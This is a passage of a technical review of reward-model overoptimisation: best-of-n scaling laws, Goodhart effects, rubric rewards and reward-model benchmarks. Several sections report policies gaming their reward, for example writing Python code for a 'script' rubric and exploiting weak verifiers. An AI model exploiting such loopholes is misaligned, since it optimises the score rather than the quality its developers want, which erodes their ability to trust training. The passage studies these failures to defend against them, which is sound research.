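The first 16 samples bring 90% of the peak gain. Beyond about 148, each extra sample makes the chosen response worse on average, and at 60,000 the result is worse than at 16. With perfect ranking, the gain would rise almost linearly with d, at a slope of about 1.3, so the shortfall grows throughout, even while the gold gain is still rising.

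The team chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve continued as the formula predicted. So, at least for these models, the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it. The proxy scores keep rising roughly linearly in d, but the team found no simple formula that fit them well enough to extrapolate.

### What moves the peak

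Larger reward models did better. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β shrank as models grew. In the worked example, halving β would double the peak gain to 2.00 and move the peak from 4 nats to 16, which corresponds to about 24 million samples.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The team warns that this threshold contradicts some of their other findings. New comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's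 size raised it by about 1.8%.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result may not hold for much stronger policies.

They did not find as clean a rule for data as for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no method can gain more than

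σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One half of the bound holds because a policy that moves K nats away from one that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K). The other half holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and contain no information about any others. Even a perfect reading of the data can therefore only find the best of the relevant responses.

For example, if M = 100,000 and p = 0.001, the data supports about 5.3 nats of optimisation, or n of roughly 540. A million comparisons would support about 7.6 nats, or n of roughly 5,400, but would raise the ceiling on the gain only from 3.3 standard deviations to 3.9.

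This model rules out extrapolation by assuming that rewards are independent, so learning that one response is good gives no information about any other. A real reward model scores responses it has never seen, so experiments are needed to test whether the bound applies to it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They had it label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the largest gain in gold reward at any n. As the number of labelled pairs, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak gain was close to linear in √(log M).

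| Proxy and labels | Fit in √(log M) | Fit in log M | Fit in √M | Fit in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, noiseless labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The numbers are R², the share of the variation that each formula explains. They clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. √(log M) fits better for the larger proxies when labels are noiseless, while log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy when labels are noisy. The evidence is therefore strong for very slow growth but weaker for this exact formula.

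The noisy labels came from sampling each preference with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of them. The same slow growth appeared despite this noise, which is reassuring, but noise can still make a large n risky. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 25% label noise in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. In the paper's own tests with little training data, it got worse beyond n = 32.

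The results of the 2026 experiment are hard to apply directly. The team found each peak using the gold reward, which an engineer with only a proxy cannot do. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning and human judges

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different law, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The gold reward still rises and then falls, but both take far more KL divergence than with best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the distance from the original grows quickly. Some of that movement changes the text without affecting its score.

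Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first gains less gold reward for the same proxy score, but later reaches a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance and only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though the team suspects this result depends on their training settings.

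Stiennon and colleagues had already seen something similar with human judges. Labellers rated best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally at the same average proxy score, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. Best of 512 moves a policy 5.2 nats, while their final small policy, trained with reinforcement learning, had moved 18 nats. Best-of-n would need about 180 million samples to move that far.

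The sharp fall in human-judged quality described earlier came from reinforcement learning, and the overoptimised examples came from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move that far. A separate test used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when samples were selected by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, than when they were selected by any of the team's reward models. It also seemed to deteriorate faster with ROUGE.

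The sharp decline that human judges saw therefore occurred much further from the starting model than best-of-n can reach. Most of the evidence that best-of-n alone can cause a decline comes from experiments with gold models or answer keys.

### Why ordinary noise cannot cause the fall

Goodhart's law says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One simple reason is noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both high quality and a lucky error, so its quality is lower than its score suggests. If X and Z both follow normal curves, Gao and colleagues show that

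expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance and both gains are measured from the average. If the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the ratio is 3/4, and a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. With equal variances, it is only 1 point better.

The ratio is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. This kind of noise makes optimisation less effective, but never makes further optimisation harmful. The same is approximately true when the error is not normal but stays within narrow limits. Since the measured curves fall, the errors either have a different distribution or depend on the kind of response.

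A small example shows how much the shape of the error distribution matters. Suppose that gold scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 responses correctly but gives the other one, chosen at random, 10 extra points. A sample of 100 usually contains none of these overrated responses, and the average gold gain from best-of-100 is about 2.3. A sample of 3,000 almost always contains at least one, and then an overrated response wins. The average gain drops to 0.9 because the winner is usually the best of only about three responses. This happens even though the errors are independent of quality, because they are rare and large.

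The other explanation is that errors depend on the response. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, following an earlier taxonomy, and think it causes most of the decline. Their example is answer length, the misleading feature in the earlier worked example. On this reading, β reflects these errors, while noise explains why the gold reward initially rises at a different rate from the proxy score. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which would then mean that they score unusual responses more accurately. This interpretation fits the curves, but the experiment did not isolate the causes.

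### When wrong answers get the highest scores

For problems with a right answer, we can see more directly when the curve should fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides the n responses into correct and incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

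The effect of going from one sample to two depends on whether a random correct response usually outscores a random incorrect one. This is ordinary pairwise accuracy. With very large n, only the upper tails matter, and the group whose highest scores grow faster wins. These two conditions give four possible patterns:

| Does a correct response usually outscore an incorrect one? | Which group dominates the highest scores? | Accuracy as n grows |
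|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| No | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% |

If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is about μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small, but the spread matters most when n is large. Best-of-n therefore improves and then deteriorates when correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the wider spread. The highest scores of the two groups are about equal at

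n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong.

Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. A random correct answer then beats a random incorrect one 71% of the time, and the accuracy of best-of-n peaks at n* ≈ 7 before falling. If we swap the two standard deviations, pairwise accuracy is still 71%, but the accuracy of best-of-n rises towards 100%. Two reward models with identical pairwise accuracy can behave in opposite ways when n is large. This limits how far we can rely on the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal loss on unseen comparisons hold up equally well at n = 1,000.

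Yano and colleagues tested six open reward models on maths and programming problems, with 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct answers usually had higher average scores, but in 71% of cases incorrect answers also had a wider spread of scores, so the theory predicts an eventual decline.

The decline can begin at a small n or at one too large to reach in practice. On a set of school maths problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores from the reward model RAMO had a mean of −2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.70 for correct answers, and a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.18 for incorrect ones. The formula gives an n* of about 22. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the means was much larger relative to the difference in spread, and the formula gives an n* in the billions or higher. These figures are rough because real scores are skewed and n* varies from problem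 to problem.

This may explain why average accuracy kept rising even though most cases met the condition for a decline. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, while accuracy on the problems that the team classed as reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

The theory also explains why best-of-n improves more slowly than the chance that the samples include a correct answer. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that n samples include no correct answer is about e^(−np), which falls exponentially with n. With an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the error of best-of-n shrinks only as a power of n, even in the favourable case.

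Yano and colleagues devised a rule that stops sampling when it estimates that n has passed n*. The rule fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treats the higher one as the correct answers. It needs no answer key. On the largest pools, it reduced computing by 21% to 32% for four reward models, and overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. It lessened the decline on the reward-hacking problems but did not remove it.

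### How far up this evidence reaches

Best-of-n can search a very large pool and still stay inside the training range. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 responses from the same policy. If those responses are independent draws, about three of them would rank in the top 1/60,000 of responses to their prompts. So even the truly best of 60,000 samples would probably be no better, relative to its prompt, than the best few responses in training. The experiment therefore mainly tests reward models at the top of the training range, where examples are sparse.

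The response that the reward model chooses can be much worse than that. As with the overoptimised summaries, quality falls because the reward model gives top scores to responses that don't deserve them, not because it misranks two responses above the range. The rising part of the curve is more relevant, because quality can keep improving from n = 16 to n = 148 only if higher scores still tend to mean better responses among the policy's best few per cent.

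The maths and programming experiments use an independent answer key, so the gold reward is not in doubt. But they only separate right answers from wrong ones, so they cannot show whether a reward model would pick the more elegant of two correct proofs.

In the other scaling experiments, the gold reward is itself a neural network. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people actually want, and their own examples include a case of it. They gave the policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and recorded the answer that a small proxy reward model selected from larger and larger pools:

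| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selects the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but selects wrong answers at every larger n. The gold score falls and then recovers, which shows that scores for a single prompt can be uneven even when the average across prompts is smooth. But the gold model scores the final answer, a pothole, above the sponge, so the experiment counts a wrong answer as the best of the five.

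## Why do mistakes about the best responses matter most?

Best-of-n sampling is one way to favour high scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is another, and in its ideal form it has an exact solution, from which Zhang and colleagues start. If the penalty has strength β, the best trade-off between score and distance multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This β is unrelated to the β in the best-of-n formula.)

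Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1.0 gains 2.7 times as much weight as one that scores 0.9, and 148 times as much as one that scores 0.5. At β = 0.01, it gains 22,000 times as much weight as one that scores 0.9. As β falls, the penalty weakens and almost all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses. The order of the others stops mattering because the policy rarely writes them.

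### Reversing the top tenth

The central theorem of Zhang and colleagues quantifies this under two assumptions. First, the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is automatically true if we measure gold reward as a percentile, where a response at 0.9 beats 90% of what the starting policy writes. Second, the proxy score is a function of the gold reward and has the same even spread, so the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but can't change the overall distribution of scores.

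The KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. The expected gold reward is

∫₀¹ g(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1))

where g(u) is the gold reward of a response with proxy score u. For a perfect reward model, g(u) = u.

Now suppose that the reward model reverses the order of the top 10% and gets everything else right. Then g(u) = u up to 0.9, and g(u) = 1.9 − u above it. At β = 0.1, about 63% of the policy's outputs come from the reversed tenth, and the expected gold reward is 0.890 instead of the 0.900 that a correct ranking would give. At β = 0.01, nearly all of them do, and the expected gold reward is 0.910 instead of 0.990.

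Zhang and colleagues plot curves for several kinds of mistake but don't list the values. The numbers below come from putting each mistake into their formula. The last row is a case they did not plot.

| Mistake in the reward model | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) | β = 0.001 (5.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 10% | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
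| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| Reverses the order of everything below the best 10% | 0.642 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Scores the worst 1% above everything else | 0.815 | 0.368 | 0.009 |

Reversing the ranking of the worst 10% of responses causes a loss of about one millionth at β = 0.1. A reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly does badly under light optimisation but almost perfectly at 3.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inaccuracy on the best responses is the main source of overoptimisation and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training.

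The table supports this, but "the top" could mean the best responses or the ones the reward model scores highest. The formula weights each mistake by proxy score, so the reward model's accuracy matters most on the responses it scores highest, whether or not they are good. If it only shuffles the order of the truly best 10%, the gold reward peaks at about 0.925 and then falls towards 0.9, so the policy still writes responses that beat nine in ten of the originals. If it gives a few terrible responses the highest scores, the policy's gold reward ends up far below the 0.5 it started from. The overoptimised summaries and the pothole answer resemble the second case much more than the first.

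### When quality is not evenly spread

Percentiles don't show how much better the best responses are. If gold and proxy scores instead both follow a normal curve, which has no ceiling, a perfect reward model at 3.6 nats raises the average response by 2.7 standard deviations. One that reverses the order of the top tenth raises it by only about 1.3, so the mistake that lost 0.08 on the percentile scale now loses half of the gain. Further optimisation widens the difference, because responses keep improving under the perfect model but stay near the 90th percentile under the other. On a short factual question, the mistake may do no harm, because the top tenth of answers may all be correct and about equally clear.

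The even spread also rules out extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy scores with heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the starting policy writes a worthless response with a score of 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score within any KL limit above zero, so a KL penalty gives no protection. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, they prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

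Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed overall. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for text that would fool it found only modest scores, and only on very improbable strings. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases. On this evidence, Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines other teams measured to errors that depend on quality, much as Gao and colleagues do.

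The theorem leaves out an important kind of error, in which equally good responses get different scores, because it treats the proxy score as a function of the gold reward. A reward model that favours length makes this kind of error, and so does one that is noisier about some kinds of response than others. Such errors can spoil the top of the ranking even when they affect only mediocre responses. If a reward model scores everything correctly except responses within one standard deviation of average quality, whose scores carry a large random error, the highest scores go almost entirely to responses from that middle band that happened to get large positive errors. None of these is more than one standard deviation above average.

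### When the policy moves beyond its starting point

The ideal policy in the theorem multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by a score, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. The ideal policy therefore only reweights outputs the starting policy could already write, and the best of these have a gold reward of 1. The scale stops at 1, so the theorem contains no above-range pairs in the sense that matters most for real training.

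*CARE* extends the argument to a policy that changes through many small updates. Each update reweights the current policy instead of the original one, so errors in the reward model's scores add up. Suppose that response A is better than B by 0.10, but the reward model overrates B by 0.15 relative to A. With a step size of 1, each update shifts the logarithm of the odds by 0.05 towards B. If the policy at first writes A 20 times as often as B, B catches up after 60 updates, and after 160 the policy writes B about 150 times as often. A small, consistent error can therefore look harmless for a long time. *CARE* acknowledges that the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular method of updating the reward will remove such errors.

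The extended version still only reweights the starting policy. A language model gives some probability to every text, so reweighting could in principle produce any response, but the responses involved can be extremely rare. The final small policy of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 18 nats from its starting policy, which corresponds to a β of about one in 180 million in the theorem. The result would therefore depend on how the reward model orders responses that the starting policy writes about once in 180 million attempts. No labeller will have compared two of those. The theorem explains why errors there would do so much harm, but it gives no reason to expect the reward model to be right or wrong.

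Real training also isn't an ideal optimiser. It draws a few responses per prompt and adjusts the policy's weights a little. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on software-engineering agents, argues that the top-scoring responses matter even here, because each sampled attempt influences the update in proportion to its score. If the highest-scoring attempt failed to fix the bug, it still has more influence than any other single attempt, though it need not dominate the update if 16 attempts have similar scores.

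*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that outputs with mediocre proxy scores can also slow optimisation. The theorem doesn't capture this because it describes only where an ideal optimiser ends up. The fourth row of the table also shows that errors about lower-ranked outputs are harmful when optimisation is light. So the claim that errors about the top outputs matter most is strongest for long, hard optimisation with a fixed reward.

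### Learning from a stronger model's answers

If mistakes about the best responses matter most, a team needs examples of excellent responses, which the policy rarely writes. The team could use answers from a stronger model, but the reward model might then learn to reward their style instead of their quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. For each of 5,000 prompts, they generated two answers from their starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4.1 choose the better one. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these comparisons and used each to train the policy. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to Qwen3-8B's, a stronger model from the same family as the starting policy. HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria that experts wrote.

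| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The reward model was a worse guide when trained only on excellent pairs than when trained on the policy's ordinary pairs. Adding excellent pairs to the ordinary ones raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model learned superficial features that a language-model judge favors. That is plausible, but the two measures also assess different qualities in an answer, and one experiment at one size can't settle the question.

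They also point out that other teams have trained Bradley–Terry models successfully on up to 20 million samples of off-policy responses, 4,000 times as many as in their test. Scarce data may therefore explain the result better than any inherent defect in the method. The practical problem remains in specialised fields such as medicine, where nobody has millions of good comparisons.

### Rubrics written from excellent answers

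The proposed solution is to replace the learned score with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric does the same job as a reward model, though it isn't a network trained on comparisons, and the policy can exploit it in the same way. The hope is that explicit criteria can capture what makes a stronger model's answer good while ignoring its style.

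GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The team then showed it two answers from a strong model and asked it to improve the rubric to tell them apart. In the multi-round version, the team scored a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric in each round and used the two highest scorers for the next comparison.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Both answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a clot in a large vein behind the eyes and recommended antibiotics, and the first rubric gave each 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric added one criterion for urgent imaging and another for the other nerves at risk, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The revision separates the answers, but whether it ranks them correctly depends on GPT-4.1's medical judgement. For instance, the second answer traced the infection back to the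 tear duct, and the new rubric gives it no extra points for that.

The team measured each rubric's accuracy by comparing its preferences with GPT-4.1's own on 1,000 training prompts. Pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B represented high quality, and pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base low quality. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on each rubric. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a pool of 16 leading models.

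| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger model's pairs | Accuracy, weaker model's pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
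| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Before training, the policy won between 5% and 11% of these contests. Refining the rubrics with four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on the stronger model's pairs but only 2.7 on the weaker model's, and win rates also rose. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined later.

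The team counted ties as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. If the rubric tied on 20% of the pairs, it ranked about as many of the others correctly as incorrectly. If it tied on 40%, it was right twice as often as it was wrong. Counting ties as errors can also exaggerate the gain from refinement, because breaking ties at random would make half of them correct. Random tie-breaking on 18% of the pairs would account for the whole gain of 8.9 points. The better training results make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but the team didn't report the number of ties, which would have settled the question.

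The gap between the two columns may also arise because two answers from the stronger model are closer in quality. Accuracy on the best responses is only loosely linked to training results. The diverse rubrics were slightly less accurate on the stronger model's pairs than the rubrics from four great pairs, but they produced better policies in all three fields.

The experiment shows less about extrapolation than the phrase "chasing the tail" suggests. No trained policy won even half of its contests with Qwen3-8B, and the answers that shaped the rubrics came from even stronger models. So the policies were improving towards a level of quality that the rubric writer had already seen. Training a policy only to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers produced a 35.9% win rate on general prompts, higher than training with the initial rubric did.

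### How long a rubric stays reliable

A fixed rubric is still a proxy, and it becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a policy's gold score on a set of research questions fell 22 points from its peak during training against a fixed rubric. The paper proposes leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step so that the policy can't settle on one template that satisfies them all.

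The experiments in *CARE* help separate the two kinds of top error in the earlier table. At every step, a language model compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a loophole, the method repairs the rubric or adds a prohibition that reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one example of a loophole, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote Python code.

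*CARE* tested each half separately on a small open model, using the win rate against GPT-4.1's answers with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 of 300 and then fell. Sharpening alone produced fast early gains but peaked around step 200. Repairing loopholes alone kept the win rate fairly steady at a lower level. Only the combination was still improving at the end, rising from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three repeated runs. We would expect this pattern from the table if bad responses with top scores cause the decline and the ability to order good responses limits how much the policy can improve. The curves can't prove this explanation, because a newly sharpened criterion can introduce new loopholes.

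A better verifier closes some loopholes but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and checked the verifier's decisions with a panel of three leading models. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who compared whole answers without it preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

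## What do reward-model benchmarks show about strong responses?

Measuring how a reward model ranks top responses usually takes a gold reward, thousands of samples and often a full training run. Most people who choose a reward model look instead at its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with ranked responses. That score can help show how well the model ranks outputs that are better than its training data only if some of the ranked pairs contain two strong responses.

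### How a benchmark item works

A typical benchmark item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second answer wrongly says "entanglement" instead, and a third makes the same mistake at greater length. One open reward model scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so it ranked the correct answer above the short wrong one but below the long wrong one. The win over the short wrong answer counts as a full success, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a lead of 0.01 means a predicted preference of only 50.25%.

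Whether a pair of responses is above the training range depends on the reward model. Two answers from a leading 2024 chatbot may be above the range for a reward model trained on weaker responses but within it for one trained on that chatbot's own output. Benchmarks give every reward model the same pairs, so a score doesn't directly measure accuracy above the training range. The most useful pairs contain two strong responses of similar quality.

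### Right answers against flawed ones

*RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format, in which each test item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include correct code paired with buggy code, and harmful requests that a model should refuse. Liu and colleagues object that benchmarks built from existing preference data often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Such pairs resemble crossing pairs, and a reward model can rank them correctly by recognising the stronger model's style.

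Scores on RewardBench are already high. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.4% for ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, and 86.1% for its own new system, RightDiff. RightDiff reads both responses together, lists their differences, writes a rubric and picks a winner, instead of giving each response its own score.

RM-Bench prevents reward models from using a stronger model's style as a clue to the better response, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in its chat, maths and programming pairs. For chat, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers. For maths and programming, they sampled it repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect answer. They then made three versions of each response (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per pair.

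When the benchmark appeared, a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward, averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons, but only 46.6%, worse than guessing, on those in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. RightDiff averaged 76.1% in 2026. This may not be the year's best score, because RightDiff was not compared with the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

RM-Bench therefore tests whether a reward model can notice an error in a polished answer. This matters for training because giving bad responses top scores was the most damaging mistake in the calculations based on Zhang and colleagues' theorem. But the benchmark doesn't test ranking among excellent answers, because it never requires choosing the better of two correct ones.

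*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by pairing one good response with three bad ones. The reward model has to score the good response highest, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The 1,865 prompts come mostly from real users, and the responses come from 20 models and some human writers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than they did on RewardBench.

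Much of that drop could come from the format, which asks the reward model to choose among four responses instead of two. If the scores of good and bad responses follow normal curves with the same spread, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the good response out of four about 78% of the time, and one that ranks 80% correctly would do so about 61% of the time. The format would then account for 12 to 19 of the 20 points, even if the material were no harder.

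The hardest domain tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, which an otherwise excellent response can break. Malik and colleagues write that leading models scored below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% in maths. A table in the same paper, apparently newer than the text, lists a Skywork-Reward-V2 model at 66.3% on precise instructions, 77.6% in maths and 84.1% overall.

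The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. This test is useful for judging strong responses because many of the best answers to a question may be about equally good. A reward model that scores some of them much higher than others will push a policy towards something other than quality. However, the domain has only 102 prompts, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it because it doesn't fit a test in which a judge must name one best response.

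### Choosing among competent responses

RMB, another benchmark from 2024, also tests whether a reward model can choose the best of several responses. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes it as covering 49 real-world scenarios. According to Malik and colleagues, it measures agreement with human or language-model judges, not correctness that a program can check. Best-of-n selection is closer to how people use reward models, but the labels are only as reliable as the judges were at telling two excellent responses apart.

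Zhou and Li's own benchmark, RMGAP, tests whether reward models can match an answer to the user's taste, not whether they can recognise higher quality. Each of its 1,097 items has four competent answers from leading language models, written in clearly different styles, and the prompt determines which one is right. In one item, a formal, terse definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time.

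### Votes between strong models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing pairs of strong responses. Half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The votes cover 20 leading or popular models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers favoured models that had already been trained with RLHF because they expected their responses to be harder to tell apart.

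They report accuracy separately for hard prompts, easy prompts and pairs of similar responses:

| Judge | All votes | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several language models voting together | 68.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 63.9% | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
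| A simple rule based on length | 59.8% | 59.7% | 59.2% | 61.3% |

Hard prompts make almost no difference to the performance of Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the test. Starling does better on them and Skywork does worse. This is mildly reassuring about difficult questions, but splitting results by prompt difficulty doesn't separate strong responses from weak ones, because both hard and easy prompts can get two poor answers or two excellent ones.

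An accuracy of 67% is also hard to interpret because each label is one person's vote, and people disagree. If users split 65 to 35 between two responses, even a perfect reward model would match only 65% of their votes on that pair. The highest possible accuracy is lower when responses are closely matched, so a low score among strong responses could reflect human disagreement as much as a fault in the reward model. But little of the accuracy need come from judging quality, since Athene-RM-70B beats the length rule by less than seven points.

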